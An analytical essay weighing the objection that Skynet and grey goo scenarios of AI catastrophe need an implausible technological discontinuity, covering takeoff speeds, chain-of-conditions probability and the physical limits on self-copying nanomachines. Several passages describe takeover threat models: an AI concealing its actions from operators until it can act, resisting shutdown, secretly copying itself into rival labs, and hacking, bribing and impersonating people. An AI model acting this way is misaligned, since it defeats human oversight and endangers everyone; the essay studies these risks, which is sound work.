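# Skynet, grey goo and the objection that AI catastrophe scenarios assume an implausible discontinuity

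## The objection, and what counts as a discontinuity

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers think that advanced AI poses such a risk. People outside the field mostly picture either a machine that makes war on humanity or a spreading mass of tiny machines that consumes the living world. Critics object that both scenarios depend on a kind of technological leap that seldom happens, and are therefore poor guides to whatever danger there is.

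In the *Terminator* films, an AI called Skynet suddenly turns on humanity and tries to take control by force. Stories of this kind often include an awakening. Reducing Suffering's *AGI continues default trends* describes the trope, in which a mere automaton "wakes up" and immediately has artificial general intelligence (AGI), an intelligence about as broad as a human's. Few serious writers hold a view this simple. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a review for policy makers, Eden (2016) reported that most essayists on the subject explicitly reject the robot uprising, and complained that critics still often attack the plots of films.

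Grey goo is a scenario in which microscopic self-copying machines run out of control and consume the living world to make more of themselves. It features in discussions of molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products by machines that place molecules one by one. An accident with such machines could cause it without any AI, but some versions suppose that an AI designs and releases them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings shaped much of the early work on AI risk, has offered a scenario of this sort as the least that a hostile and sufficiently powerful AI could do. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* quotes his version, in which the AI orders proteins by e-mail and persuades someone to mix them into a first tiny factory.

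Nintil thinks that such scenarios are a common reason why people do not take AI risk seriously: readers meet advanced nanotechnology developed overnight and stop there. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whose remarks of 2019 Nintil also quotes, put the worry in more general terms. The stories often involve "massive jumps in the capabilities of a single system", he said, and it isn't clear that anyone should expect such jumps. Set out as an argument, the objection runs:

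1. The scenario can happen only if technology breaks sharply from the way it has advanced so far.
2. Such breaks are rare, and AI shows no sign of one.
3. So the scenario should not be the main model of existential risk from AI.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has come close to making the whole argument. According to its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, two outcomes "arguably" require a large discontinuity: one party gaining the power to dominate the world, and a single deployment of AI that decides the outcome. How important it is to plan for them therefore depends on how likely a discontinuity is, and the group thinks one is not very likely. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated in 2020), also by AI Impacts, lists ten events in the history of technology that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead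 of its trend, and 53 smaller or less clear cases. The group then reviewed the arguments that AGI would be an exception and found them uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it "simply absurd" that research could take AI from clearly below human level to obviously above it in days or hours, because scientific and engineering projects do not work on such timescales. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* rejects the idea of a threshold, arguing that no particular level of capability has special significance and that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world.

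The argument has a gap, though, because it draws a comparative conclusion from premises that don't compare scenarios. A scenario that needs a rare event can still be the best model of a catastrophe if every other route to catastrophe is even rarer. To support the conclusion, a critic also has to show that some less abrupt route is more likely, or at least that it deserves more of the planning.

The objection also does not show that the abrupt scenarios are impossible. AI Impacts calls the matter an open question, and Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who is the best-known defender of gradual progress, still gave a fast transition about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is too low to make a fast transition the main forecast, but it is high for something that could end the world.

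The objection also doesn't show that AI poses no existential risk. Nintil considers an AI with fast reactions, a perfect memory and better planning than any human's, but without nanotechnology beyond what biology can do, runaway self-improvement or superhuman powers of persuasion, and finds that this AI would still pose "plenty of risk". Nintil gives the AI an explicitly harmful goal, so the exercise addresses what a hostile AI could do, but not whether anyone will build one. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, found no true singularity among past transitions going back to the invention of writing, but still ascribed "singularity-class tail risks" to AI. People might also lose their influence slowly, without a sudden jump, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state.

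### Four things called a discontinuity

Both premises refer to a break, and writers on AI use "discontinuity" for at least four different things. One is a jump to a level far above the earlier trend. AI Impacts measures such a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old rate of progress.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity by calculating how many years a jump would have taken at the previous rate of progress, then subtracting the years that actually passed. AI Impacts reports only discontinuities of at least ten years, and calls those of at least a hundred "large". Suppose the best AI system's score on a test rose by 5 points a year for a decade, from 50 to 100, and a new system scored 150 a year later. The 50-point gain represents ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the year that passed leaves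 nine, just below the threshold. In AI Impacts' own example, a measure rises by two units a year to 600, then reaches 800 five years later. The 200-unit gain represents a hundred years of progress, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts subtracts expected progress from actual progress, so it records no discontinuity when a field stands still for a century and then makes all the progress people had expected of it at once. The group also excludes measures that go from zero to something, because they are uninformative. For example, the first scooter of any brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters.

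The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends on the curve fitted to past data. If the record of the invented test held only the first and last scores of the decade, exponential growth of about 7 per cent a year, which doubles the score in ten years, would fit as well as a straight line. On the exponential curve, the jump from 100 to 150 is a little under six years of progress rather than ten. AI Impacts leaves the choice of curve to its researchers' judgement, leans towards exponential curves in doubtful cases, and reserves the word "robust" for clear departures from an established trend. Ten years of progress is also a much larger advance in a field whose abilities double every few months than in a slow-moving one.

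An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, without a jump in level. Suppose the same test score climbs by 5 points a year until some date and by 15 a year afterward. No new system scores much higher than the last, yet after ten years the score is 100 points above the old trend. AI Impacts uses a rule of thumb to distinguish accelerations from discontinuities. It keeps the old trend after one surprising data point and generally starts a new, steeper one after two in a row. The feared feedback loop in which AI improves AI would be an acceleration. AI Impacts grants that it would not strictly count as a discontinuity, but adds that if growth became fast enough soon enough, people living through it would hardly notice the difference.

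In a concentrated lead, one project holds far more capability than any other, whether or not the field as a whole advances suddenly. For example, two laboratories might make the same steady progress three years apart, and a chart of the best system in the world would show no sudden jump.

People fear that such a lead would bring a decisive strategic advantage, which EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as a superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Whether a technology gives its owner that advantage depends on the owner's rivals, so one that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing today. Domination is also, perhaps, much harder than destruction. The catastrophe would be no smaller if an AI wrecked civilisation and perished with it, without ever dominating anyone.

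The AI usually expected to hold a decisive advantage is a superintelligence, one that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. An AI might far exceed unaided humans and still have no great edge over humans who work with other AIs nearly as good, so superintelligence brings no decisive advantage by itself if the rest of the world keeps pace. But in a field that moves very fast, a lead of a few months may be a large lead in ability, and a company or a government can keep a secret for that long. So AI Impacts was right to write "arguably" when it tied decisive advantage to a jump.

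Finally, the word can refer to a sudden outcome in the world, which may follow from capabilities that grew smoothly. An example in Astral Codex Ten has an AI whose effective IQ starts at a tenth of a point and triples every year, and which people can measure only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal prints a paper about improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is the same throughout, and AI Impacts' method, applied with an exponential trend, gives a jump of zero.

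In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their debate, Yudkowsky describes how a small, ordinary improvement in an AI's abilities could abruptly change its behaviour. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators has every reason to wait until it can hide all of it, and then it can act. It may gain that ability only hours later. "Physics is continuous", he wrote, but its results do not always look smooth to a human brain.

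When people state the objection loosely, they confuse two of the four uses of "discontinuity". Skynet and grey goo both plainly involve a sudden outcome, but the historical record behind premise two is a record of jumps in level. The rarity of such jumps doesn't by itself show that an abrupt uprising is unlikely. To repair the argument, the critic has to show, for each scenario, that the abrupt event requires a jump in capability or a concentrated lead. The critic may be able to do this. Yudkowsky expects the underlying progress to break its trend, as well as a sudden outcome, much as humans broke away from chimpanzees, so a critic who argues against jumps is at least arguing against something that a leading proponent believes.

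### Takeoff, slow and fast

Much of the dispute over breaks in AI progress has gone on under another name. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the clock. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on the subject, gives the practical reason for the classification, which is that the speed of takeoff affects what anyone could do in response. It also gives his simple model:

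rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles and the difficulty stays the same, progress is twice as fast. The model doesn't require a jump, because effort that rises smoothly but steeply could produce a takeoff that is fast by Bostrom's definition.

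AI Impacts complains that the criteria for whether takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, proposed a test based on economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, a growth rate of just under 3 per cent. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Christiano claims that takeoff will be slow, with several years of growth far above today's rate before output first doubles in a single year.

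He argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much growth and military power. Yudkowsky denies that the second claim follows from the first. He replies that a forerunner may contain 95 per cent of the technology and have far less than 10 per cent of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the brain that humans have, but they don't build spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

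According to Astral Codex Ten, a slow takeoff would give people clear warning and time to test AIs slightly below human level, and power would remain spread among governments and companies, with no one in control. In a fast takeoff, people would have little warning, and whoever had the first human-level AI would decide what happened next.

A takeoff can be slow in Christiano's sense but not in Bostrom's. Suppose world output doubles over four years and again in the fifth, while AI goes from human level to superintelligence over the same five years. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test but moderate on Bostrom's scale, and most people living through it would probably find it faster than any earlier change. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. The comparison describes a model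 by Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

Conversely, progress that is gradual in technology can be fast by the economic test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. While the first part is small, it can grow rapidly and hardly affect the total. By the time AI has a major effect on world output, it is close to transforming the whole economy. Regulation could have the same effect by keeping useful AIs off the market, and so could an AI that concealed its abilities. In 2021, Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until everybody died. If he is right, the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test however AI's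 abilities had developed, and economic data would have given no warning.

Partly for this reason, writers on the subject have moved from asking whether takeoff will be fast or slow to asking whether progress will be continuous, as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes. Christiano had guessed that the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI would last years, but progress could be continuous with a shorter gap. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) distinguishes a sudden emergence of AGI from explosive change once AGI exists. The two need not go together, though people tend to assume they do. AGI could arrive by small steps and then set off very rapid change, or arrive suddenly and change things at the pace of any other invention.

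### The word "singularity"

Older writing on AI often uses one term for all this. Eden concluded that every careful account of a technological singularity combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration means a rising rate of growth, for example in economic output or in computing power for a given price. His idea of discontinuity is harder to classify. He compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which no outside observer can see, and uses it to mean a turning point in human history after which nobody can foresee what follows. Eden says such a turning point may take a few hours or decades.

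A break in foresight that lasts for decades is not one of the four discontinuities above. It can happen without any measure leaving its trend, any project taking the lead, or any single event being abrupt. The historical rarity of technological jumps therefore does little to show that a singularity in Eden's sense is unlikely. It is evidence against the versions with a sharp jump, which are the ones Skynet and grey goo bring to mind.

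Eden's division also makes it possible to reject one part and keep the others. The physicist Eric Chaisson does this, in what Eden regards as a powerful counterargument to the singularity. Chaisson tracks the rate at which energy flows through a given mass, and finds that it rises through galaxies, living things and aeroplanes. He accepts that the rise is accelerating and that superintelligence may come next, but sees no reason to think that this step would matter more than earlier ones. That may be true on a cosmic scale, but a person could agree with Chaisson about the rise and still think that AI might kill everyone.

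Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI has left the normal course of technology, and they mix meanings of discontinuity in much the same way. The tests are whether simple scaling models still predict AI performance, whether AI systems materially improve themselves without human oversight, whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm, whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, and whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years. Only the first bears directly on a jump in level. AI could pass that test and fail the last if every benchmark stayed on its trend line but the line was too steep for institutions to adapt in time.

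## Skynet and the machine uprising

*Terminator 2* (1991) tells how Skynet begins. A company called Cyberdyne develops a new kind of processor, and the American military installs it in bombers, which fly without crews and with a perfect record. The government then funds Skynet, a computer system that replaces human decisions in strategic defence. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires nuclear missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies at home. Three billion people die, and the machines then build an army to hunt down the survivors.

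Skynet's awakening does require a jump in level of capability. In 25 days it goes from a defence computer to a strategist that outwits its operators. No other machine in the film's 1997 comes close, so Skynet also has a concentrated lead. The screenwriters explained the jump by having Cyberdyne's engineers copy their processor from the remains of a machine sent back from the future.

Self-awareness is separate from ability. AI Impacts' method for identifying discontinuities excludes changes from zero to something, so consciousness that appeared overnight would not count as one. The danger also doesn't depend on consciousness. Nintil, for example, stipulates that the AI in its scenarios is not conscious but still considers it dangerous.

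Some academic writers still rely on machines becoming conscious. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion of them connect loss of control with mental states such as consciousness or sentience. The writers tend to assume that machines will reach these states. The reviewers ask how consciousness is supposed to emerge from more of the same computing, which is a fair question about any argument that needs a conscious machine. However, they don't count how many of the 81 papers need one, and they didn't review the blogs, books and commentaries that, by their own account, dominate the debate.

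Skynet needs only a motive to turn hostile, not a technological break. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, disputed the motive in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that such stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and added that a computer would need emotions to want anything. But a chess program pursues checkmate without feelings. Most people who fear AI don't expect malice either. In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes the usual argument that a superintelligence would destroy humanity because doing so is convenient and serves its goals, much as people have wiped out other species. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish a task once it is off. Skynet's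 motive in *Terminator 2* is self-defence, so the film is closer to the researchers' worry than its reputation suggests.

A machine would get command of nuclear weapons only if people handed it over, which they could do with old technology. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives the example of Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to launch a counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were killed. (Officers in a bunker reportedly kept the final say, so the Soviet Union may have delegated less than he suggests.) Such a system needs no intelligence. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* runs on conditions stored on tape. They think a flawed, not very intelligent AI is more likely to set off a nuclear disaster than a superintelligent one. The launch would be sudden without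 a jump in any capability, but it would be an accident rather than an uprising.

The robot army is the least plausible part of the story. A general nuclear war would wreck the power stations, ports and chip factories that Skynet runs on. Richards and colleagues make this dependence central to their case. AI systems cannot maintain themselves, because people mine the metals, ship the parts, lay the cables and build the data centres. A superintelligence would presumably know this and keep people alive. It would need a fully automated economy to do without them, and robotics isn't advancing nearly as fast as AI. So Skynet needs either a jump in robotics and manufacturing, or an economy that machines were already running before the war. Such an economy would take a long time to build, and Richards and colleagues regard each major step towards it as a checkpoint at which people could intervene.

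They also deny that more intelligent species naturally exterminate less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause the extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them likely more intelligent than plants. This is a good argument against treating intelligence as the whole explanation of extinctions, but it is less reassuring about AI, because the plants killed other species without hunting them or competing for dominance.

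### The chain of conditions

Shermer's first objection concerns the form of these stories. They involve a long series of conditions, and if any one of them fails the catastrophe doesn't happen. He quotes a version by Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering, which has five "ifs":

1. People succeed in building an AI equivalent to a human.
2. The AI comes to understand fully how it works.
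3. It then succeeds in improving itself until it is superintelligent.
4. It starts to consume resources, by accident or from malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

Winfield concludes that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable". That conclusion depends entirely on the probability of each step, which he does not give, so a person can accept that catastrophe requires all five steps and still think it likely. If each step has a 50 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. At 90 per cent a step, it is 59 per cent. The chance of all five reaches 50 per cent when each step is about 87 per cent likely, and falls to 1 per cent when the steps average about 40 per cent.

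The words "once the earlier ones have happened" matter. The correct rule for a chain is:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1 to 3) × P(5, given 1 to 4)

Judging each step separately, without assuming that the earlier ones have happened, can badly distort the answer. Suppose that the first four steps have a 50 per cent chance each, and that someone thinking of computers in general gives the fifth, failing to pull the plug, a 10 per cent chance. The total is 0.6 per cent. But by the fifth step the computer is a superintelligence that has already begun to take resources. If the chance of failing to stop that machine is 80 per cent, the total is 5 per cent, eight times higher. Dependence between steps can also lower the total. If the fourth step happens slowly and in plain sight, people are more likely to act, and the fifth becomes less probable. Richards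 and colleagues in effect claim this about their checkpoints. If five events have a 50 per cent chance each when judged separately, the chance that all of them happen can be anything from zero to 50 per cent, depending on how they are related.

Multiplying the probabilities of Winfield's steps also gives the risk only if every step is necessary, and two of them may not be. Engineers could build a superintelligence themselves, without the AI understanding or improving itself, and Nintil's scenarios assume hardly any self-improvement. Without those two steps, the second and third, three remain, and at 50 per cent each they give 12.5 per cent.

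Finally, the chain argument estimates the chance of only one route to catastrophe. If there were three independent routes, each with a 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one leading to catastrophe would be 1 − 0.97³, or about 9 per cent. The routes are unlikely to be independent, since all of them require somebody to build a powerful AI. If they always succeeded or failed together, the total would be 3 per cent. In any case, the total can't be lower than the chance of the most likely route. The argument works well against the *Terminator* plot, because every extra detail, from the Russian counterattack to the robot army, makes that exact story less likely, but it is much weaker against the general claim that an AI might somehow take control by force.

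None of these percentages is an estimate. Bareis and colleagues complain that calculations in this field seem more objective than they are, and the spread of results supports them. Among the papers they reviewed, one argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while another suggests that one type of AI system could reduce the likelihood of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, to about 0.05 per cent. But the complaint applies equally to the word "improbable", which also expresses a probability estimate.

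Much therefore depends on whether people could turn the machine off. Scientific American quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, asking whether people wouldn't notice an AI takeover and start turning off the computers. The column also mentions the "big red button", an off switch that Google's DeepMind had worked on. In *Terminator 2*, the operators notice and try to turn Skynet off, and their attempt starts the war. Nielsen gives a more ordinary reason for doubt, which is that nobody could easily turn off Facebook or X, even if they did more harm than good, because society has come to depend on them and powerful interests support them. The comparison is weak for a machine that is openly killing people, since few would defend it, but much stronger for the years before that, when the machine is useful and the evidence against it is unclear.

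Shermer also argues from history that AI has developed more slowly than people predicted, which leaves time to build in checks, and that apocalyptic predictions have always failed. Those failures are very weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a success, though they do show that people are prone to false alarms. Shermer has elsewhere called fears of runaway AI a variation on one of the oldest myths, in which humans play God with their technologies and lose control of them. The myth's familiarity may explain why the fear spreads so easily, but it doesn't show that the fear is wrong. The argument from slow development is better, but it depends on the pace staying slow and on people using the time to build in checks.

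### What the two sides argue about

The objection assumes that people who warn of extinction have something like Skynet in mind. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) offers some evidence on this. The study covers 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that has featured many leading figures in AI. Two language models separately broke the guests' arguments into premises and conclusions, and a third compared and merged the results. This produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. Existential risk was the most frequent topic, with 82 conclusions, of which 43 were pessimistic, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral.

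The study prints two of the arguments in full. In the optimistic one, the AI researcher Yann LeCun makes almost exactly the objection from discontinuity. He calls the doom scenarios implausible because they assume that an uncontrollable superintelligence will emerge suddenly. He expects gradual progress, with safety improving along the way as it did in jet engines, and he denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate.

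The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the pessimistic argument, and its 31 listed premises include neither a sudden emergence nor an inborn desire for domination. Yampolskiy claims that nobody can control a superintelligence, that it may deceive its makers, that no test can rule this out, and that a single failure could be fatal. One premise is that the potential for harm grows in proportion to capability, which is the opposite of a jump. Even if all of LeCun's objections to sudden emergence are correct, they don't address most of Yampolskiy's argument. According to Truong and colleagues, the two men disagree about whether people can control an advanced AI through its design.

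The rest of the sample shows a similar division. The researchers paired each pessimistic conclusion about existential risk with each optimistic one, found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs, and looked for the earliest premise on which the two speakers differed. They conclude that the dispute is mainly about whether complex systems behave as their designers intend or develop unforeseen properties, and has little to do with moral values. The guests of one podcast are not a random sample, and language models filled in unstated premises in nearly all the arguments, including the premise, attributed to LeCun, that his opponents think intelligence inherently leads to domination. Still, the study is evidence against treating the hostile uprising as the standard case for AI risk.

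### An uprising with ordinary weapons

Some writers accept that the *Terminator* story is silly but argue that a takeover could happen by duller means. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* takes its title from the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while the technicians' screens showed false information. The essay starts with a superhuman, misaligned AI that gives the company hosting it a steady supply of advances. The AI encourages the company to keep quiet about their source, and secretly breaks into rival laboratories to install copies of itself. Companies that shut their adviser down out of fear fall behind. The AI then persuades one laboratory to let it build helpful robots. Within a few years, all the major powers use them in their economies and armed forces, perhaps under the pressure of a war that the AI has arranged. By then people depend on AI to tell them what is going on,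 and it can tell them whatever it wants. It could kill people with drones, a virus or the household robots, and the essay treats the choice as a detail.

The essay addresses the strongest point in Richards and colleagues' case. It accepts that automating the economy is much harder than killing people, but in its scenario the AI waits until people have finished automating it. Checkpoints protect people only if they are willing to stop, and the essay plausibly argues that they might not be, because they would have commercial and military reasons to continue at each one.

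But the essay still assumes some discontinuity. Its AI is already vastly superhuman when the story opens and can break into every competitor undetected, so a single system holds an extreme lead. One reader objected that the plan would fail before anyone died if other AIs of similar strength were defending their owners, or if people kept control of the robot factories, drones and virus laboratories. The essay also describes an alternative that needs no break-ins or single leader, because the leading AIs all turn against people or make a deal with one another. This version requires many AIs to be misaligned at once and able to trust each other, and the essay offers little evidence for either.

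Nintil examines more carefully how much of the science fiction a catastrophe requires, using the pared-down AI already described, which has no advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or superhuman persuasion. This AI is a descendant of today's language models and runs on familiar kinds of chip, and any weapons it designed would look familiar to a present-day engineer. It can do any mental task that a living human can do, but a hundred times faster. Its goal is to make the Earth uninhabitable, so it has no need to keep the economy running after its victory, and the argument from dependence is much weaker in its case.

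According to Nintil, the danger also depends on an AI's surroundings. A data centre in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and the same machine in seventeenth-century London would be severely constrained. An AI today could rent computing power from firms that hardly know their customers, and could impersonate people by voice and video, because so much of life now takes place through screens. On this view, a society can become more vulnerable by moving more of its business online, even if AI doesn't advance. Nintil suggests that preparing the world to withstand hostile AIs may be easier than making every AI safe.

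Nintil doesn't say how quickly this AI arrived, and it could have come at the end of a smooth trend, so the objection from discontinuity doesn't apply. The exercise does assume that safety research has failed. Nintil notes that some researchers dislike Skynet as an example, but calls it a great one. It is for studying what a hostile machine could do, since the reason for its hostility hardly matters there, but that reason matters a great deal when estimating how likely the catastrophe is.

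### Danger without a rogue machine

Nielsen thinks the debate over rogue AI has misled people. They are used to technology that humans control, so they find it hard to believe that an AI could go rogue, and they dismiss existential risk along with that scenario. He thinks the danger lies in the power a superintelligence would make available, whoever uses it. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity. A rogue superintelligence is a special case in which the AI itself is the recipe. If there are other recipes, an obedient AI that found one for the wrong person would be as deadly as a disobedient one. There are people who would want such a recipe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse, and police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people.

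Anyone who attributed most of the danger to rogue AI, and then stopped believing in rogue AI, should lower their estimate of the total danger by a lot. But it would be a mistake to lower it to nearly nothing without examining the other dangers. Nielsen gives no data on how many people make this mistake. The other dangers also need their own argument, and he admits that no recipe for ruin is known and that people's intuitions about whether one exists differ greatly according to their training.

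Nielsen also still predicts "a major discontinuity in individual capability" unless governments or companies deny individuals the use of these systems. As evidence that discontinuities happen, he cites Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. In a later essay, Nielsen argues that new threats often call for a response from the whole of society, and that societies change only as fast as their institutions. An acceleration in science would therefore be enough to open a gap between the dangers people discover and the defences they have, even if no single invention jumped ahead of its trend.

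Critics often ask for a convincing account of how the catastrophe would happen. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, explains why they seldom get one. A convincing recipe for killing everyone would be dangerous to publish, and any plan that a human can write out in full does not, by definition, need superhuman intelligence. He acknowledges that these obstacles would exist whether the fears were well founded or "total baloney". They excuse the vagueness but give a sceptic no reason to be persuaded. Nintil is less willing to accept the vagueness, because the laws of physics are roughly known and the first moves of a hostile AI are not hard to guess. It would send requests over the internet, then hack, bribe and impersonate, and eventually it would have to give orders to people or build robots. People can watch for each of these moves and make it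 harder.

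## Grey goo and self-copying machines

Unlike Skynet, grey goo in its original form needs no mind or motive, only a machine that copies itself and a failure to contain it. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described the scenario in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that brought molecular manufacturing to a wide public. He feared that readers would be so taken with the benefits that they would ignore the dangers, so he set out a worst case in which tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat anything would drive out real bacteria, travel on the wind and destroy the living world within days.

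### Drexler's arithmetic

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint the calculation behind the fear. Drexler's machine has several robot arms of about a million atoms each, a tape that carries instructions, a device to read the tape, and a simple computer of about 100 million atoms. The parts come to less than 150 million atoms, and he assumed a billion to be safe. If the machine can place a million atoms a second, roughly the rate at which a fast enzyme handles molecules, it finishes a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Then both machines start on another copy:

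number of machines after t seconds = 2^(t / 1,000)

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough time for 36 doublings, which would turn one machine into about 68.7 billion (2^36). If only the first machine made copies, it would make 36 in that time.

At this stage the whole population would weigh a little over a milligram, assuming it is mostly carbon. Drexler estimated that if the machines kept doubling, they would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. But he imagined them in a bottle of chemicals, which would run out long before then.

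The same calculation gives an equally absurd result for ordinary life. A gut bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions. At that rate, its descendants would outweigh the Earth in about 44 hours. This has not happened in the more than three billion years that bacteria have existed, because they run out of food.

Drexler's formula depends only on time, so he had to assume that the limits that stop bacteria don't apply. He assumed unlimited material in a convenient form. In a later version of the design, which Freitas and Merkle also describe, the machines sit in a special chemical bath that supplies their fuel and ingredients. He also assumed that heat is no problem. If building a kilogram of machines gives off 100 million joules, as Drexler later estimated for this kind of chemistry, then a kilogram that copies itself every 1,000 seconds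 gives off 100 kilowatts. A ton gives off 100 megawatts, as much as a small power station, and nothing in the bottle could carry that heat away.

Two more assumptions are easier to miss. The first is that the machines never wear out, but Freitas and Merkle point out that a real copier would probably fail or suffer damage after some number of copies. The second is that every machine can always reach fresh material. In a spreading mass, only the machines at the edge can, so the mass grows far more slowly than by doubling.

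### Heat, speed and detection

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, estimated these limits after Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned about self-copying machines in *Wired* magazine. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) starts with the worst machine he considers plausible, which has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. Living matter on Earth weighs about five trillion tonnes, 23 per cent of it carbon. With no other limits, the descendants of one such machine could turn all that carbon into copies in two to three hours.

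He adds that the planet itself is safe, because rock contains almost no usable energy. Its natural radioactivity yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while designs for nanomachines need at least 100,000. Living matter would suit the machines much better, since it supplies both carbon and fuel. The plants and animals on a square metre of land contain about ten times the energy that the brightest sunlight delivers there in eight hours. But they contain the elements in the wrong proportions. The designs of the time needed so much sulphur that waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower, though better designs might need less.

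Machines that drift at the speed of the wind need about a month to reach the whole globe from a single point of release, but six hours from ten thousand points spread evenly over the Earth. So distance would also slow down an accident at one laboratory, but it would hardly hinder an attacker who had placed machines around the world beforehand.

Heat is the limit that Freitas relies on most. He assumes the same 100 million joules per kilogram, about five times what a kilogram of wood gives off when it burns. Converting the entire living world would then release about 5 × 10^23 joules. The Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets warmer. On Freitas's formula, a planet 4°C warmer radiates about 10^16 watts more than before. Dividing the first number by the second gives 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months. Faster machines have to run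 hotter, as his figures show:

| Average surface temperature | Shortest time for the conversion |
|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C of warming) | 19 months |
| 27°C | 4 months |
| 47°C | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 100°C (water boils) | 12 days |
| 227°C (wood can catch fire) | 3 to 4 days |
| 727°C | under 6 hours |

His simplified Earth starts at 8°C because he leaves out the greenhouse effect. By the same formula, converting the living world in two hours would heat the surface above 900°C. The machines' food would burn, and so would the machines if they were made of diamond. The oceans could in principle absorb the heat of burning the whole living world and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree, but the heat wouldn't reach them in time. Air is a good insulator, and the machines would be releasing the heat right on top of their food.

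This creates a trade-off between speed and secrecy. Fast machines show up at once as hot spots, and slow ones leave people months or years to find them. Machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds while keeping the Earth at or below 27°C would have to slow down after converting only a thousandth of one per cent of living matter, with about 17 doublings still to go. Extremely slow machines would also have to outpace regrowth. Freitas estimates that they would need to consume between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter a year to do so.

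Freitas concludes that every scenario he examined "appear[s] to permit early detection by vigilant monitoring". His calculation supports this less firmly than it seems to, because it depends heavily on the machines wasting energy. Drexler thought that a nearly reversible process might give off a thousand times less heat, which would cut the 19 months to about 14 hours. Freitas replies that nobody has a design for such a process, and that a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would probably be wasteful. He may well be right, but this is an engineering judgement rather than a physical limit.

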